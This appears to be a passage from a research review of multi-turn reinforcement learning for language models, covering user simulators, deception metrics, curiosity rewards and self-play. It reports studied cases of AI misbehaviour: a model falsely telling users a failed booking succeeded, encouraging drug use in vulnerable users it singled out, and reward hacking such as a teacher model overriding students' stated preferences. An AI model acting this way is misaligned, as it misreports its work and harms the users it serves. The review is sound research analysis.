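$$\text{err}(F,H)=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h\in H}\min_{f\in F}\lVert h-f\rVert+\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f\in F}\min_{h\in H}\lVert f-h\rVert$$

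The first sum grows when some kind of real user has no simulated counterpart, and the second grows when a simulated user resembles no real one. This second check matters because a search aimed only at fooling the classifier could find strange behaviour that the classifier accepts. The winning programs produced practical instructions, such as leaving the order number out of the first message or answering one question at a time.

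Sixteen annotators then judged 87 retail conversations. They took the new simulated users for human 80.4% of the time, compared with 80.0% for real users and 46.5% for the standard simulator. This is better evidence of realism than a consistency score, though it covers only retail conversations.

Chopra and colleagues also trained two customer-service agents from the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, one on conversations with the standard simulator and one on a mixture that included the new personas. Thirty-six people held 239 chats with the agents, following cards that suggested what to ask for. The agent trained on the mixture completed 36.4% of its tasks, compared with 29.5% for the other. Chopra and colleagues call this a 23% improvement, which is a relative figure. If the chats were split evenly, the raw gap of seven points is only slightly larger than its standard error. The evidence for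 a fall in unwanted actions, from 18.6% of chats to 10.2%, is somewhat stronger. In a comparison that adjusted for the task, the agent trained on the mixture had about double the odds of success.

This is encouraging evidence that better simulators can produce better agents. But the agents learned by imitating successful conversations, so the study doesn't show how they would perform if trained with multi-turn reinforcement learning, where a policy has many more chances to exploit a simulator's quirks.

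### Rewards that favour misleading people

An agent trained with a realistic simulated customer can still learn to deceive. In LMRL-Gym's Car Dealer task, for example, the dealer's goal is a high price, and a buyer with a false belief about the car may pay more. Multi-turn training could make deception worse, since a model can create a false belief early in the conversation and benefit from it later.

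Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found that a model can learn to manipulate and deceive users even in conversations of one or two turns. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model's ticket-booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users asked for support with a harmful habit such as drug use, and the model learned to encourage the habit.

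The model could also single out vulnerable users. When only 2% of the simulated users in the therapy setting rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to give it to them and behaved normally with everyone else. It did so even when the vulnerable users' descriptions didn't call them gullible. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity barely detected the change.

The ratings came from language models, and the researchers argued only that a minority of real people might rate this way. Attempts to train over up to ten steps were unstable and did not significantly increase harm. So the study supports the worry about rewarding models for users' approval, but it does not show whether longer planning makes manipulation worse.

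### Measuring deception by what the listener believes

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, tried to measure deceptive dialogue and remove it through training. Jaques, Levine and Yarin Gal (Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute) are joint senior authors. Jaques's lab at the University of Washington still listed the paper as a preprint in November 2026.

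In the paper's model of a conversation, the speaker knows several yes-or-no facts, φ. Each message can state a fact truthfully, state it falsely or leave it out. The listener is naive and takes any stated fact as very probably true. After the conversation, a language model estimates the listener's beliefs *b*, and the measure, belief misalignment, compares them with the beliefs at the start:

$$R_{\text{mis}}=\frac{1}{n}\Big(\lVert\phi-b_n\rVert_1-\lVert\phi-b_0\rVert_1\Big)$$

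Here *n* is the number of messages the speaker sends. A positive score means the listener ended up further from the truth. In one of the paper's examples, a buyer starts with two wrong beliefs about a house and has none after three honest messages, which gives a score of (0 − 2)/3 ≈ −0.67.

Belief misalignment can detect deception even when the speaker doesn't lie. In another example, a charity worker talks warmly about a planned kitchen and never mentions that the charity has not yet helped 100 children. A judge looking for deceptive sentences found none, but belief misalignment was 0.25.

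Twenty annotators rated 60 dialogues for deceptiveness. Their ratings correlated at 0.79 with belief misalignment and at 0.74 with an older measure, deceptive regret, which counts any change of belief, true or false. Three measures that scored each message separately had lower correlations, from 0.58 to 0.67. With only 60 dialogues, the difference between 0.79 and 0.74 is too small to show whether belief misalignment or deceptive regret is the better measure.

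The measure can also penalise a sensible answer. One nutrition scenario stipulates that cutting out all carbohydrates boosts energy. The simulated nutritionist says that doing so can lower energy in the short term and that a balanced diet often works better. That is ordinary advice, but it counts as misleading here because the patient comes to doubt the stipulated "fact".

### How often models deceived

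The team tested eight models from 2024 or earlier in four scenarios. A seller invited a buyer to view a house, a nutritionist advised a patient, a charity worker asked for a donation, and two agents divided a set of items. According to the abstract, models were deceptive in about 26% of turns under ordinary instructions, and models trained with RLHF were deceptive at a "rate of 43%". These figures can't be compared, because they appear to come from different measures. Across the four scenarios, the judge called an average of 26% of messages deceptive, while belief misalignment, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, averaged 0.43.

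A fairer test of RLHF compares two Llama models before and after instruction tuning, the stage that includes it. These are their rescaled scores:

| Scenario | 8B, before | 8B, after | 70B, before | 70B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House showing | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Nutrition | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Charity | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Dividing items | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

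Scores rose only in the house scenario. Abdulhai and colleagues write that tuned models often became more deceptive when dividing items too, but scores did not rise in that task for either Llama pair. The house result fits the worry that more capable models mislead when it helps them sell, though it comes from only two pairs of models.

Instructions to deceive raised deception by as much as 31%, according to the abstract. In the house scenario, though, telling the seller to lie raised the deception score for only three of the eight models and lowered it for four, while telling the seller to be honest raised it for five. The researchers suggest that the models may overcorrect. The score may also reflect something other than honesty, such as how much the buyer learned.

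The rescaling makes the scores harder to interpret. Raw scores for the house generally ran from −1 to 0.5, with 0 meaning no net change in the buyer's accuracy. A raw score of 0 would become 0.67 if that range were rescaled linearly, or 0.5 if the measure's symmetric theoretical range were used. Either way, an average rescaled score of 0.49 means that buyers typically ended up at least slightly better informed than when they started.

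### Training a more honest seller

The team then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the house scenario, using low belief misalignment as the reward. If *d*<sub>t</sub> is the buyer's distance from the truth after message *t*, the changes from message to message add up to the overall change:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(d_t-d_{t-1})=\frac{d_n-d_0}{n}$$

The reward therefore depends on what the buyer believes at the end of the conversation. A false impression does not lower the seller's reward if a later message corrects it, and an omission lowers the reward only if it leaves the buyer worse informed.

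| House scenario | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Imitation of dialogues | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Imitation of filtered dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| KTO, rewarded for honesty and success | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| PPO, rewarded for honesty | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The reported 77.6% reduction is the fall from 0.49 to 0.11. Task reward also fell by about a quarter, although Abdulhai and colleagues describe the loss in task performance as insignificant. Some loss is to be expected, because a seller who admits that a house is small and noisy will probably persuade fewer buyers to visit. Imitating filtered dialogues halved the misalignment score with almost no loss in task performance, which makes it a strong alternative when sales also matter. Prompting models to be honest was unreliable. With such a prompt, Gemma-2-27B scored 0.33 and Llama-70B scored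 0.75.

The result shows that a model can learn to leave a simulated buyer better informed when training rewards it for doing so. It does not show that such training would make a deployed model honest. The experiment covered one small model, five facts and a trusting buyer. The reward also requires a list of the true facts and an estimate of what the listener believes about each. Developers rarely have either for a real conversation about someone's health or finances.

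Training against one measure of deception can also lead a model to manipulate users in other ways. Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from their training data. In the booking task, this stopped the model from claiming false successes, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead. A seller trained on five facts could likewise mislead buyers about a sixth without losing reward.

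## Rewards for learning about the user and training by self-play, 2025–2026

In *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) estimated what kind of person the user was and rewarded the model for finding out. Abdulhai and colleagues had instead estimated what the listener believed, in order to reward honesty. Jaques is the 2025 paper's last author, and Abdulhai and Lior Shani are also authors, but Levine is not. Shani's 2024 work supplied the baseline method and one of the two tasks.

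Many ways of personalising a chatbot rely on a long history with each user, which new users don't have. Multi-turn RLHF should in principle solve this by teaching the model to ask questions, but Wan and colleagues give two reasons why it often doesn't. The reward comes only at the end of the conversation, so it is hard to tell which early question helped. And if most users in training are alike, the model can do well by treating everyone as typical. If 80% of users need the same advice, for example, always giving it works 80% of the time, and the model's first clumsy attempts at asking questions may well do worse.

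### How the curiosity reward works

In this set-up, each user has a type *u*, hidden from the policy, that stays fixed throughout the conversation and affects both their replies and what they would rate highly. After each exchange, a separate language model called the user model reads the conversation and produces a belief *b*, which assigns a probability to every type. The policy receives an intrinsic reward, an extra reward for learning something, when this belief improves. Another language model plays the user, and another scores the whole conversation at the end.

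In its general form, the reward for a turn becomes

$$r'_t=r_t+\gamma\,\Phi(b_{t+1})-\Phi(b_t)$$

where *r* is the task reward, γ the discount factor and Φ, the "potential", measures how good a belief is. The simplest choice for Φ is the probability that the user model gives to the true type. Another version uses the logarithm of that probability.

Researchers call this potential-based reward shaping. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that it leaves the best policy unchanged. Over a conversation with *T* replies, most of the added terms cancel:

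$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\big[\gamma\,\Phi(b_{t+1})-\Phi(b_t)\big]=\gamma^{T}\Phi(b_T)-\Phi(b_0)$$

The starting belief is the same for every policy because it is set before the model's first message. The other term disappears if the potential is set to zero when the conversation ends. Every policy's expected total reward then shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. Shaping can make the best policy easier to find, because it rewards a good question immediately.

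The theorem doesn't quite cover the reward that Wan and colleagues used. They left out the discount factor and rewarded the difference Φ(*b*<sub>t+1</sub>) − Φ(*b*<sub>t</sub>), so the theorem applies exactly only without discounting. With discounting, the omission adds a small bonus of (1 − γ)Φ(*b*<sub>t+1</sub>) on every turn. The potential's value at the end of the conversation probably matters more, because if it doesn't return to zero after the last reply, the policy earns extra for finishing with a correct belief, whether or not that belief helped with the task.

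### Rewarding the change or the level

An alternative is to reward the policy on each turn for the accuracy of the user model's current belief about the user's type. Suppose there are two types, and the model's probability for the true one rises from 0.5 to 0.7, then to 0.9, and stays there.

| Exchange | Probability of true type | Reward for the change | Reward for the level above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
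| Start | 0.5 | – | – |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Total | | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Ten more exchanges at 0.9 would add nothing to the first total and 4.0 to the second. Rewarding the level therefore encourages the model to keep talking after it has learned all it needs, and Wan and colleagues found that models trained this way had longer conversations. Rewarding the change also gives the model no net reward for making the user model less accurate about the type and then more accurate again, because the loss cancels the gain.

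### Results on exercise advice and teaching

Wan and colleagues designed a task called Exercise Recommendation, in which the model plays a health adviser. It questions a simulated user over several turns and then recommends a fitness strategy. It earns the task reward only if the strategy is the right one for that user's profile. The starting model, trained by imitation, succeeded 54% of the time. Multi-turn RLHF, which already trains on whole conversations, raised this to 68.5%, and the best version with a curiosity reward reached 87.5%.

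The baseline did noticeably worse with new users than with users from its training. Wan and colleagues suspect that it had memorised links between superficial details about users and the right strategies. A model that asks questions to work out a user's type can do the same with new users. This explanation is plausible. Success in this task is easy to check because each user has one correct strategy.

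The other task, Education Dialogue, is closer to ordinary conversation. A teacher model explains a topic to a simulated student who prefers either stories or hands-on activities. Adapting to the student is only part of a good lesson. Gemini 1.5 Pro compared pairs of conversations, one from a model trained with a curiosity reward and one from the multi-turn baseline. On personalisation, the model rewarded for the change in accuracy won 75.25% of comparisons, and the model trained with the logarithmic version won 74%.

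The plain version had a win rate of only 40.25% on overall conversation quality, so its lessons suited the student better but were otherwise worse. The logarithmic version had a win rate of 57.5%. The theorem doesn't predict this gap, since it implies that both potentials have the same optimal policy. The gap must come from how training searches for that policy or from how the implemented reward differs from the theorem. A developer would therefore need to test the choice of potential on each task.

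### When the model changes the user

Wan and colleagues also tried rewarding the policy whenever the user model became more certain, whether or not the user model was right. The measure of uncertainty is entropy, which is highest when every type seems equally likely. A reward for reducing entropy doesn't need to know the user's true type, so it would be much easier to use with real people. With two types and a starting belief of 0.5, the rewards compare as follows (using natural logarithms):

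| Reward | True type rises to 0.9 | True type falls to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy | +0.40 | −0.40 |
| Change in log accuracy | +0.59 | −1.61 |
| Reduction in entropy | +0.37 | +0.37 |

If the user model's probabilities were always well calibrated, the last two rewards would be equal on average, because both would measure how much the user's replies reveal about their type. They differ when the teacher can make the user model confident and wrong. The user model also receives the teacher's messages, so a lesson full of hands-on activities presumably makes it more confident that the student is a hands-on learner. The teacher can therefore collect the full entropy reward from every student by always pushing the user model towards the same type.

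Models trained on entropy did very well with one kind of student and badly with the other. In one conversation, the student said they preferred stories, but the teacher insisted on a hands-on lesson. Wan and colleagues call this "controlling behavior". The multi-turn baseline hacked its reward differently, by settling on a "role-playing video" style that matched neither kind of student. The model that scored its lessons didn't account for the student's type and gave this style high marks.

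Rewarding accuracy largely fixed the problem, because the student's assigned type stays the same even if the teacher persuades the student to abandon it. But this requires a label for each user, which developers have for simulated users but rarely for real ones. Developers could train the model on simulated users and then release it, since it needs no labels after training, but the doubts about simulated users apply here too. The education experiment also used small models from Google's Gemma family, no human students and only two learning styles, while real people don't divide so neatly into types.

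### A discriminator for live music

In her NeurIPS 2025 talk, Jaques paired the curiosity reward with a method for keeping a model's output varied and realistic. Yusong Wu, Stephen Brade and colleagues, including Jaques, developed the method in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025). Their model accompanies a musician's live melody with chords. It has to respond immediately, without access to the notes that come next, and recover when its predictions are wrong.

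Reinforcement learning helps a model adapt in real time, but the reward for chords that fit the melody is easy to hack. The model learned to repeat simple chords that nearly always score well, much as Jaques's 2019 chatbots collapsed into a few cheerful replies.

Wu and colleagues added a reward from a discriminator, a second model that learns to distinguish the policy's output from real music. The policy earns more when the discriminator takes its playing for real. The idea comes from generative adversarial networks, in which two networks train against each other. If *p* is the distribution of real music and *q* that of the policy, the ideal discriminator in a standard network of this kind rates an output *y* as real with probability

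$$D(y)=\frac{p(y)}{p(y)+q(y)}$$

The discriminator encourages variety by giving lower ratings to chords the policy overuses. For example, if the policy plays only one chord, and that chord makes up 30% of the chords in real recordings, the discriminator rates it at 0.3/1.3 ≈ 0.23. It gives a rating of 1 to any chord that appears in the recordings but that the policy never plays. The policy therefore earns more reward by trying the neglected chords, until it uses each about as often as musicians do. In practice, the reward for fitting the melody also affects how often the policy plays each chord.

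A KL penalty has a related aim, but it compares the policy with a frozen model one step at a time. After several identical chords, the frozen model may also assign a high probability to another one. A discriminator can learn that such repetition distinguishes the policy's output from its examples, and it can adjust when the policy finds a new way to exploit the reward. Using this method for conversation would require recordings of the kind of dialogue developers want, since the discriminator rewards resemblance to its examples, including their faults.

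### SPIRAL and games against itself

Self-play avoids the need for a simulated human by having the model play against itself. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), on which Jaques is the corresponding author, tests whether playing games this way makes a model better at mathematics and other reasoning tests without any training on such problems. It uses three short text games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a three-card version of poker) and a simple negotiation. The games are zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss.

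A single language model plays both sides, and an instruction tells it which role it has. It writes out its reasoning before each move. It receives a reward only at the end of the game: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Training raises the probability of everything the winner wrote and lowers the probability of everything the loser wrote. The opponent is the same model, so it improves at the same rate.

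Some roles are easier than others, which can distort the training signal. Moving first in tic-tac-toe is an advantage, for example, so a win by the first player says less about how well it played. Liu and colleagues therefore keep a running average *b* of the results for each game *G* and role *p*, and subtract it from the result *R*:

$$b_{G,p}\leftarrow \alpha\,b_{G,p}+(1-\alpha)R_p,\qquad A_{G,p}=R_p-b_{G,p}$$

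If first players average 0.4, a win in that role counts for 0.6. The second player averages −0.4, so a win in that role counts for 1.4. A single average for both roles would not help, because the two players' rewards always sum to zero. Without the separate averages, the model stopped reasoning within about 200 training steps and wrote almost nothing except its moves, and its reasoning score fell from 44% to 40%. With them, it kept writing out its reasoning, and the score rose from 40% to 47%.

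The team trained five models for up to 400 steps of 128 games and tested them on eight benchmarks, mostly in mathematics. For comparison, they also trained each model to imitate 25,000 games by Qwen3-32B, a stronger model. These are the average scores:

| Model | Before | Imitation of games | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
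| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Surprisingly, training on tic-tac-toe and a three-card poker game raised the model's mathematics scores. Liu and colleagues argue that the games teach general habits of reasoning. They used GPT-4.1 to look for these habits in 290 games and 46,792 mathematical solutions. Late in training, the model worked through cases one by one in 72% of games and 71% of solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions, understandably, since fewer mathematics problems call for it. These counts fit the explanation, but they don't show that the games caused the habits in mathematics or that the habits caused the higher scores.

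### What else could explain the gains

A rival explanation is that self-play mostly brings out abilities the models already had. The first three models in the table gained 8 to 10.5 points. They are base models, which had not yet had the usual training to follow instructions and work through problems. The other two had already had that training and gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points. If the games taught new ways of reasoning, these two should arguably have gained more.

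Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the untrained base model won 17.5% of its tic-tac-toe games, while random moves won 24.5%. In Pig Dice, a simple dice game that was not part of the training, it won 0.2%. Scores that low suggest that it often failed to make a legal move or follow the instructions. After self-play it won 99.8% at Pig Dice, but an ordinary instruction-tuned model won 97.6%. Learning to give a usable answer could also explain some of the gain on the mathematics tests.

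Imitating games also accounts for more than half of the improvement in both Qwen base models. Self-play then adds 4.8 points for the smaller model and 3.5 for the larger, which is a better estimate of its contribution. Training on Kuhn poker alone brought Qwen3-4B-Base to 43.4, only 1.1 points below its score after training on all three games. This result only weakly supports the paper's claim that different games build complementary skills, at least on these benchmarks.

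Rulin Shao and colleagues had reported in 2025 that even random rewards could raise some models' mathematics scores, apparently by strengthening habits from earlier training. Liu and colleagues also tested whether this explained SPIRAL's gains by training a model against an opponent that moved at random, and the model's performance collapsed. Training against a fixed opponent, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, helped at first, but the gains levelled off and were smaller than those from self-play.

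This makes it unlikely that just any noisy reward would have worked, but it doesn't rule out the broader idea that useful rewards bring out existing abilities. The evidence that fixed opponents lead to "exploitation" is also weaker than it looks. The model's win rate against Gemini rose from 0% to 62.5%, but a model that was simply getting better would show the same rise. In self-play, the win rate stays near 50% by design.

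SPIRAL shows that multi-turn training can work with no human data and a reward based only on the final result, at least in short games. It provides little evidence about conversation, since its benchmarks test single answers to single questions. Zero-sum games may even teach an assistant the wrong lessons, because its user is not an opponent. In Truth and Deception, a game where one player tries to lead the other to a false answer, the model's win rate against Gemini rose from 49.6% to 84.0% without any training on that game. Much of this gain may again reflect basic competence, because the instruction-tuned model's win rate was 75.5%. Liu and colleagues suggest trying cooperative games next, which would be closer to helping someone.

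### Learning from a teacher's corrections

A model that asks good questions also has to use the answers. Martin Klissarov, Jonathan Cook and colleagues, including Jaques, worked on this skill in the Google DeepMind report *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026). In-context learning means using information from the conversation so far without changing the model's weights. The team found that leading models struggled to do this with corrections on hard reasoning problems.

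Their training turns problem-solving into a conversation in which the model attempts a problem, a teacher comments in ordinary language, and the model tries again. Models trained this way became much better at learning from feedback. Practice on mathematics also helped them use feedback in coding, puzzles and mazes. This transfer is easier to explain than SPIRAL's, because the model uses the same skill in training and testing, and only the subject changes.

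Klissarov and colleagues also trained the model to predict what the teacher would say. A model that can anticipate a criticism can revise its answer without a teacher present. The curiosity experiment also involves predicting something about the other party, but it uses a separate user model to make the prediction and provide a reward, while here the policy itself learns to predict.

Users' corrections are less reliable than a good teacher's. A model that has learned to trust every correction might abandon a correct answer when a user wrongly objects, so developers would need to train and test it on mistaken feedback too.
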